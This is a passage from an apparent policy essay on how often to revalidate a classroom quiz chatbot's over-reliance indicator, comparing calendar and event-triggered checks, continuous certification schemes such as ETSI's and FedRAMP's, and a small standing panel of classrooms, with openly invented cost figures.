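That is a typical change of about one percentage point a week. One pair of rounds gives only a very rough estimate, which is negative if the rounds differ by less than about seven points. Certifiers could pool their rounds if their indicators and products are similar enough.

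This example also violates the simple formula's assumption that checks are precise. With errors of five points per round, the uncertainty just after a check is about as large as the drift over half a year. Zhang and Esposito's full formula accounts for this and gives an interval of about 25 weeks, compared with 29 from the simple version.

### Intervals in other fields

Certifiers in other fields often check once a year. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for bodies that certify management systems (an organisation's procedures). As quoted by IAF, it requires a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in recertification years, and the first within 12 months of the certification decision. Recertification normally comes every three years, although IAS (2021), an accreditation body, notes that an industry's own scheme can set a different cycle.

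European Accreditation (2019), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, treats the yearly audit as a minimum. If an audit is delayed into the next year, the certifier should document why and may have to suspend the certificate in the meantime. But IAF allowed postponements in exceptional circumstances.

NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), from India's accreditation board, already applies requirements from ISO/IEC 17021 to bodies that certify AI management systems. An auditor can learn much about procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff. But a yearly audit could confirm that the developer follows its change procedure perfectly and still not detect that the quiz indicator misses most harmed classrooms.

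According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which build the most powerful models. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same start date. The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate. In addition to the annual audit, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

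Laboratories that calibrate scales and thermometers can determine and review their own recalibration intervals, using methods in GSO's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), the Gulf states' edition of an international guide also known as ILAC-G24. An earlier version, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), lists the "staircase" method first. In this method, a laboratory lengthens the interval after an instrument passes and shortens it after a failure.

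A certifier could use a staircase for the quiz indicator, for example by lengthening the interval from 26 weeks to 39 after a pass and shortening it to 13 after a failure. It would have to cap the interval, because an indicator that has passed four times can still fail with the next screen. A pass is also weaker evidence than it is for a thermometer, because a laboratory can compare a thermometer with a reference as often as it likes, whereas each round of classroom visits produces one imprecise estimate.

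Calibration practice also suggests smaller checks between full revalidations. A note that OIML (2022) added to the guide lists intermediate checks and process control, alongside regular calibration, as ways to keep measurements traceable to a standard. For the quiz indicator, an intermediate check might mean visiting 12 randomly chosen unflagged classrooms each term and revalidating fully if two or more turn out to be harmed. After the two-draft update, this check would trigger a full revalidation about 53% of the time. If nothing had changed since certification, it would still trigger one about 12% of the time. The test is weak, but it requires only 12 visits rather than 310.

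Intelligence testing is unusual because psychologists have measured how scores drift over time. Average scores rose by roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so an old reference sample inflates today's scores. Publishers renew the samples about every 10 to 20 years. That interval suits a slow change across a whole population, but it is too long for a chatbot, whose developer can change a screen within hours.

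*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an organisation may keep using an AI system, sets shorter intervals when the possible harm is greater. By default, an authorisation lasts at most 90 days in the most urgent of four tiers, 180 in the next and 365 in the other two. If a certifier rated over-reliance as 2 on the framework's four-step scale of consequences, the quiz chatbot would get 180 days when it had many users and weak or outdated evidence for the indicator, and 365 days otherwise. This approach agrees with the formula, in which a larger κ shortens the interval. But Srivastava offers the numbers as illustrations, does not derive them from any rate of drift and has not tested them.

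The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves organisations to decide how often to revalidate. NIST's *Measure*, part of its voluntary guidance on AI risk, recommends assessing whether existing metrics still work "on a regular basis" throughout a system's life. It suggests that organisations document what an "appropriate interval" would be for checking that a system is still accurate and unbiased.

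### New models arrive faster than fieldwork ends

Even a yearly check is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Iacono's chronology includes seven models that companies released or announced within 12 weeks in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Model |
|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 Preview |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 |
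| 16 July | Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 |

By late July, about nine weeks after Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind had also published Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Fieldwork can easily take that long. If seven observers each visit one classroom a day, 310 classrooms take about nine weeks, plus time to recruit schools, train the observers and analyse the results. Two observers would need 31 weeks, longer than the 29-week interval between rounds. A quiz chatbot built on Gemini 3.5 Flash could have switched to that model's successor just as the seven observers finished.

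The developer doesn't have to adopt every new model, and a certificate can require it to keep the old one for a while. Release dates therefore show only how often the model behind a chatbot could change. The actual frequency has to come from the developer's update history.

Delay also adds a cost, because the evidence ages before it is used. If the average visit is ten weeks old by the time the certifier acts on the results, the drift during those weeks costs an extra κ × q × 10, or about $7,400 a week in the invented case. Revalidating more often doesn't reduce this cost, because the delay is the same for every round. Halving the delay would save about $3,700 a week, so a certifier that already checks at about the right interval would do better to hire more observers than to schedule more rounds.

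Indicators taken from the research literature are even more out of date when certifiers adopt them. Iacono audited 40 studies that tested generative AI models and were published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, or 395 days in the 25 journal articles. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies by hand and coded them alone, so the figures don't describe the field as a whole. But if the fieldwork behind an indicator is as old as the models in those journal articles, a yearly limit will have passed before the certifier reads the study. The certifier should therefore count the interval from the last day of fieldwork, not from the day it issues the certificate.

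### A calendar limit for what the triggers miss

If checks follow only a calendar, their timing is unrelated to when changes happen. An indicator that breaks at a random moment stays broken for half an interval on average before the next check begins, or 26 weeks under a yearly rule. In a year without changes, a check only confirms what the certifier already believed.

Event rules prompt revalidation sooner than a fixed schedule and avoid visits when nothing happens, but they work only if someone notices the event. The 24 teachers who stopped reading their quizzes still changed a few words, so no event would have triggered a visit to their classrooms, though a fixed schedule would have.

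A calendar limit also catches small changes that add up. In Srivastava's scheme, a patch triggers a review only if the evidence depends critically on the part it changes. He says the scheme doesn't model what happens when many patches accumulate, and he leaves each organisation to set a limit. Twenty minor edits to the chatbot's standing instructions might each be too small to trigger a review but together change how teachers use it. Observers who visit when the year is up will see the combined effect without needing to know which edit caused it.

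Several proposals therefore combine a fixed time limit with events that trigger revalidation. Zietsman wants a governance document to name the events that end its validity, an interval that applies regardless of events, and the person responsible for starting revalidation. Srivastava requires a review when the evidence's validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. Mirto and colleagues also ask for explicit conditions under which evidence about AI agents expires, including which warning signals are sufficient and how much must be revalidated.

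Good triggers justify a longer calendar interval. Zhang and Esposito recommend calculating q only from movement that a firm's own records don't explain, since the firm can run a check after every deploy anyway. Similarly, if triggers catch three-quarters of the variance in an indicator's drift, q falls to a quarter of its size and the interval doubles, from 29 weeks to 59. However, the certifier should start with the shorter interval and lengthen it only if untriggered revalidations keep showing that the indicator still works.

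The certificate also has to state which checks restart the period until the next revalidation. A full set of visits after an update should restart it, because the observers have measured sensitivity and specificity again. Comparing logged edits with the quizzes that pupils received should not, because that only tests whether the log is accurate.

The certificate should also show the indicator's revalidation date separately from the certificate's own expiry date. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects management system certificates that show only a one-year expiry within a three-year cycle. A quiz certificate that followed European Accreditation's approach would carry a date up to three years away, and a head teacher could easily assume that the indicator is valid until then. Srivastava's rule is safer for this purpose because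 it doesn't let an authorisation outlast the evidence it depends on.

For the quiz chatbot, one full revalidation every school year is a reasonable starting point. The developer would make major updates only in the summer holidays, apart from urgent fixes, and observers would visit classrooms in the autumn term, once teachers have settled into the new version. A year is within the 14 to 62 weeks that the formula gives for expensive fieldwork at Zara's rate of drift, but this is weak support because the costs are invented and the drift rate comes from a different kind of measurement. The certificate should label the interval as a guess. If revalidation is overdue, the certifier should stop converting flags into estimates of harm until the visits are complete.

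## Whether certification can be continuous

In continuous certification, a certificate's status depends on evidence collected continuously, not only at periodic audits. For example, a computer could count the chatbot's unedited quizzes every night and suspend the certificate as soon as the indicator flags more than 25% of classrooms. Detailed rules for such schemes exist for AI systems and cloud services. These rules mainly cover performance and security, so applying them to an indicator of harm is an extrapolation.

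### From a legal requirement to an automated check

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a technical specification, TS 104 008, from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Under it, the provider of an AI system first gathers every applicable requirement from laws, standards and its own policies. Where these conflict, law takes precedence over standards, and standards over internal policy. The provider then translates each requirement, step by step, into something a computer can measure. ETSI's example is an invented assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might reveal personal data. The last column applies the same steps to the quiz chatbot.

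| Step | Ticket assistant | Quiz chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quality dimension | Privacy and accountability | Teachers' judgement |
| Risk | Summaries or logs reveal names or phone numbers | Teachers hand their decisions over to the chatbot |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs | Teachers review the quizzes they hand out |
| Metric and limit | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data, at most 0.5% | Share of classrooms flagged, at most 25% |
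| Measurement | Automated scan of logs and sampled outputs | Automated count of unedited quizzes |
| Frequency | Weekly and at every deployment | Weekly and at every deployment |

The provider has to justify each limit by the system's intended use and describe how uncertain the measurement is. All of this goes into a machine-readable file that configures the automated checks. Stakeholders approve the file at the start, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

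An assessment can start on a planned date, when the provider deploys a new model, or in response to an event such as data drift or falling performance. Software then collects the evidence, compares it with the limits and writes a report. In the example, the scan finds personal data in 0.3% of outputs and log entries, and the assistant passes.

The kind of assessment determines who decides the result. In a self-assessment, the provider records the status itself. In a third-party assessment, an outside body reviews the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. For a certificate, an accredited certification body audits the report and decides whether to issue or revoke it. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the certification body's software can renew or revoke automatically by reading the evidence continuously. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification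 body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly.

The ticket assistant's pass depends on the scanner, just as a chatbot's pass depends on the quiz count. If the scanner misses half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true leak rate is 0.6% and the assistant should have failed. ETSI requires providers to identify such uncertainty, but its worked example gives no error rate for the scanner.

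### How FedRAMP checks cloud services every few days

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, has a newer route to certification called 20x, which relies heavily on automated checks. Providers must meet a set of security indicators, which describe the outcomes a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that a May preview of the 2026 rules cut these from 60 to 46, partly by moving ten into other rules. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider logs and monitors changes to the service. Others are much harder to automate, such as whether staff training works and whether executives support the provider's security goals.

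FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a set of rules for the pilot phase, requires the provider to keep checking that its measures work. It calls this persistent validation and distinguishes it from verification, which confirms, for example, that a firewall has the right settings but not that it blocks traffic. If the checking process itself breaks down, the provider has to treat the breakdown as a vulnerability and fix it.

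FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the frequencies, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) adds a yearly outside assessment. For 20x services in the two middle classes of certification, the requirements are:

| What has to happen | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks the machine-based parts | Every 7 days | Every 3 days |
| Provider checks everything else | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
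| Independent assessor covers all the indicators | Every year | Every year |

For Class A, its least demanding class, FedRAMP only recommends a monthly check of the machine-based parts. The detection rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

Even in a continuous scheme of this kind, people review results and make decisions less often than machines produce the results. The May preview replaces monthly submissions with shared reports every three months. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), each government agency uses the shared information to make its own risk decisions.

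FedRAMP has also changed how providers report updates. They used to ask for permission before a significant change, which FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes as one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) replaces most of these requests with notices:

| Kind of change | When the provider gives notice | Example involving AI |
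|---|---|---|
| Routine | Never | None given |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | A new model in an approved AI service, with no new exposure of government data |
| Transformative | At least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and within 5 after completing the checks | A new AI capability that uses government data differently, for example for training |

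A change to a different certification class still requires a new assessment. The provider decides which category a change belongs to and keeps records that FedRAMP can inspect. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes.

These categories would not protect the quiz indicator. A developer could reasonably call the two-draft screen a normal improvement and send no notice, or call it adaptive and send notice two weeks after release. FedRAMP sorts changes mainly by their effect on security, and the new screen exposes no data. A quiz certificate needs the rules described earlier, which sort changes by whether they threaten the assumptions behind the indicator.

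FedRAMP's reason for dropping permission requests still matters. If schools have to stay on the certified version until observers finish their visits, the developer may end up maintaining a separate, older product for them. Protecting the indicator this way becomes a greater burden the longer fieldwork takes.

### A machine can read the log but not the teacher's judgement

The quiz certificate rests on four claims. A computer can recheck the pass claim every night because that check only needs the flags. It can also recheck much of the log claim if pupils receive their quizzes online, by comparing those quizzes with the original drafts. For the coverage claim, it can report whether new kinds of teachers have arrived. It can't recheck the accuracy claim from the log, because the log doesn't record lost judgement.

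This difficulty is smaller for a firewall. Software can send it forbidden traffic and observe whether the traffic gets through, so the test and the outcome are nearly the same. Checking the firewall every three days doesn't show, however, whether services that meet all 46 indicators suffer fewer breaches. Software can't test a teacher in a comparable way. An observer can give a teacher a draft with two wrong answers, but if the chatbot did this every week, teachers would learn to look for planted mistakes, and some mistakes would reach pupils.

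ETSI's scheme automates the part of an audit where people are most needed for the quiz indicator. In a traditional audit, auditors collect evidence through interviews, observation and documents, which ETSI calls fieldwork. Its scheme replaces this with software that reads logs, model parameters and data samples. ETSI requires every metric to be demonstrably related to its requirement, and it asks providers to use earlier results to improve their metrics. But if those results consist only of flags, they can't show that the flags have stopped tracking harm.

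Suppose a certifier is running the quiz count under ETSI's scheme when the two-draft screen is deployed. The deployment triggers an assessment, which finds flags in 16% of classrooms, and the chatbot passes. It passes again every week for the rest of the school year. Each time, the old formula gives an estimate that about 9% of classrooms are harmed, when the true share is 20%.

Repeating the count makes this worse because it makes the wrong figure look precise. If chance alone shifts each weekly estimate by about five percentage points, it shifts the average of 36 independent weeks by less than one point. The 11 points of error from outdated accuracy figures remain, because every estimate uses the same figures. A living certificate would renew on this evidence without human review.

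In another of ETSI's examples, a provider could correct a metric without correcting the problem. A hypothetical model forecasts sales for an online shop, and software calculates an index of how far live data have moved from the training data. The index reaches 0.27, above its limit of 0.20, so the provider plans to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining will probably lower the index even if the forecasts don't improve, because the new training data will resemble the live data. The shop can at least check the forecasts against the next week's sales, whereas a school may not find out for years what harm a teacher's loss of judgement has done.

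### Why automate anything?

Speed is the best argument for continuous checks. A weekly check finds a broken log after three and a half days on average, compared with half a year for a yearly audit. A certifier would want to know within days about a change like the unexplained jump in the interview agent Zara's scores. Automated checks can also cover every classroom, and a developer can't prepare for them as it can for an auditor's visit.

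Automated checks can also save money for fieldwork. If software confirms that the screen, the drafts and the log are unchanged, observers don't have to investigate them and can spend their time with teachers. FedRAMP similarly expects automation to reduce costs and prevent unnoticed drift. These arguments support automating the log and pass claims, but not the accuracy claim.

Having people check the accuracy claim continuously would be far too expensive. A weekly round of 310 classroom visits, at the invented price of $1,000 each, would cost about $11 million over a 36-week school year. Automation also costs money. ETSI expects organisations to have monitoring infrastructure, staff who can turn requirements into metrics, and a named person responsible for the risks of each system. A large developer may already have most of this, but a small one may not.

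FedRAMP's automated checks mainly monitor machines, whereas a continuous quiz certificate would monitor teachers' work. ETSI's list of evidence includes what users type and how the system answers, and its two examples keep measurement results for 180 and 365 days. Teachers may reasonably object to a permanent record of how carefully they read. They may also start changing one word per quiz to avoid being flagged.

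The certifier can reduce both problems by having software on the school's side calculate the count and send only totals. It should leave out schools with so few teachers that a total would identify someone. Fieldworkers need to match flags to particular classrooms, but only in classrooms that have agreed to visits, and the agreement should forbid schools from using flags to judge staff. With only totals, however, the certifier will find it harder to work out why a count has changed.

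ETSI's scheme limits the certifier's independence because the provider chooses the metrics, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence. The certifier may have to accept the metrics formally, but it still depends on data from a company that could lose its certificate. FedRAMP requires assessors to examine the measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots. Its pilot rules also require assessors to combine numbers with expert judgement, and bar them from recommending whether the service should pass, because FedRAMP makes that decision itself.

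A quiz certifier would need at least as much access. It should be able to use the chatbot through ordinary teacher accounts that the developer can't recognise, draft a few quizzes, hand them out unedited and check that the log counts them correctly. It also needs to recruit schools directly, because a developer who chose the schools could pick good ones, and even one who only knew which schools the observers visit could treat them better than the rest.

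### A mixed design with a small panel of classrooms

A certifier can combine automated checks with fieldwork if it uses the checks only to flag possible problems with the accuracy claim, which it can do at any time, and relies on classroom visits to resolve them. A reassuring automated count is then never a reason to treat an accuracy figure as valid for longer.

The automated part would run every week. Software would use test accounts, with the same screen that teachers use, to check for changes in the drafts, the screen and the log. Other software would track the share of classrooms flagged and the mix of users.

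Observers would visit a small standing panel of classrooms every term. For the quiz chatbot, the panel might have 30 classrooms, drawn from those where the indicator was right at certification. Ten would be harmed classrooms that it flagged, and 20 would be unharmed ones that it didn't flag. If observers later find that the indicator doesn't match the teacher's judgement in two or more classrooms, the certifier would fully revalidate the indicator.

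Choosing classrooms with a known history makes a small panel sensitive. After the two-draft screen, half of the correctly flagged classrooms lose their flags, so about five of the panel's ten would lose theirs, and the chance that at least two do is over 99%. The previously suggested check of 12 random unflagged classrooms would trigger a revalidation only 53% of the time.

The panel can also catch the failure that did not show up in any automated signal, in which 24 of the 144 careful teachers began changing a few words without reading the rest. There is about an 89% chance that the panel's 20 careful teachers would include at least two of these 24. With visits every 12 school weeks, observers would find them after about six weeks on average.

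These figures assume that observers make no mistakes. If each observer misjudges one classroom in 20, the panel would raise a false alarm in about 45% of terms. Sending a second observer to each classroom with a mismatch would cut that to below 1%, provided the two observers make their mistakes independently. The panel would then also miss a few real cases. Some mismatches would occur even with a valid indicator, since it has always missed one harmed classroom in five.

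The panel has other weaknesses:

- **Changed behaviour.** Teachers who receive a visit every term may start reading their quizzes again. Replacing a third of the panel each year allows the certifier to compare new members with old ones.
- **A duty to help.** Observers can't watch ten teachers whom they know to be struggling and do nothing. The school should offer support, and when a teacher recovers, the certifier needs a replacement from the latest full revalidation.
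- **No estimate of accuracy.** The certifier chose classrooms where the indicator was right, so it can only look worse later. A panel can warn of a problem, but it can't give a new figure for sensitivity.

When the panel or an automated signal triggers a study, or the developer announces a relevant change, observers follow the revalidation steps described earlier and visit more classrooms. A full revalidation is also due every school year, as suggested earlier, even without a trigger.

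Monitoring after deployment is the sixth and last stage of CIRCLE, the framework that Schwartz and colleagues applied to a school chatbot. A panel is one way to do this monitoring, but to support a certificate it must be able to reopen the earlier stages. For example, if observers notice that teachers have stopped reading the essays the chatbot marks, they should take this finding back to Stage 1, where teachers and the community help define the harm. Adding a quick count of unread essays to the dashboard would skip the work that made the first indicator plausible.

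Srivastava's R-BED framework offers a way to keep the records of such a design. Each record lists the exact configuration the evidence came from, its expiry date and what it depends on. When something changes, only the evidence that depends on it becomes invalid. Srivastava also wants an independent test of whether the monitoring works. A certifier could have a test version count clicks as edits, without telling the staff who run the weekly checks, and see whether they notice.

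R-BED accounts for harm that occurs without any technical failure, so it suits cases where people over-rely on a chatbot that works perfectly. But Srivastava does not claim that the framework improves decisions, and nobody has validated its parts in practice. Its review periods are only illustrative, so they can't justify the schedule proposed here.

Three rounds of 30 visits would cost $90,000 a year at the invented price. A yearly revalidation at $320,000 would bring the total to $410,000, not counting second visits, automated monitoring or triggered studies. Spread over 200 classrooms, that is more than $2,000 each, which no school would pay. Over 20,000 classrooms it is about $20 each, because the number of visits depends mainly on the precision the certifier wants and hardly on how many people use the product. Certification would therefore cost large developers much less per classroom.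 Small developers could share the cost of recruiting schools and training observers, but each product would still need its own accuracy figures.

### What the certificate says while a check is pending

A certificate needs a status for the weeks between an alarm and its resolution. ETSI lists three results: compliant, partly compliant and non-compliant. In the sales example, the report gives the status as temporarily non-conformant and sets a correction deadline eight days later. A deadline is a good idea, but none of these results fits a case where the system may be fine and the measure is in doubt. Srivastava's rule that an unresolved question must never count as safe comes closer to fitting such a case.

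The quiz certificate could use the following statuses for its claim about over-reliance, separately for each version of the chatbot:

| Status | When it applies | What schools may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is in date and no trigger is open | Harm is within the certificate's limit |
| Under review | An automated signal has moved and the certifier is looking for the cause, for at most 15 working days | The last estimate, shown with its date and a warning |
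| Unresolved | Classroom visits are due or under way, or the review has run out of time | Nothing about over-reliance |
| Defeated | Visits show that harm is clearly above the limit | The chatbot has failed on over-reliance |

The 15 days are a guess. The review has to be short because the developer benefits from it, but visits need more than the eight days in ETSI's example. An unresolved claim should expire after one school term if the developer has delayed the visits. If the certifier lacks observers, the claim stays unresolved, but the developer shouldn't lose the whole certificate for that reason.

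Suppose the developer considers the two-draft screen a routine improvement and releases it in October without notice. Within a week, a test account receives two drafts instead of one, and the claim goes under review for the new version. Someone who knows the fieldwork sees that the log records a click as an edit, which breaks one of the listed assumptions. The claim becomes unresolved for the new version that day, although the indicator has improved from 24% to 16%. The claim is still supported for the old version, so the certifier asks the developer to make that version available again. The certifier could also withdraw the certificate because the developer failed to give notice.

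Seven observers can make the 88 visits in about two and a half weeks once schools have agreed. As in the earlier revalidation, they find that the indicator has failed but can't tell whether harm is above the limit. The claim therefore stays unresolved for the new version until the certifier visits more classrooms. The public register should show that status where a head teacher will see it before choosing the product.
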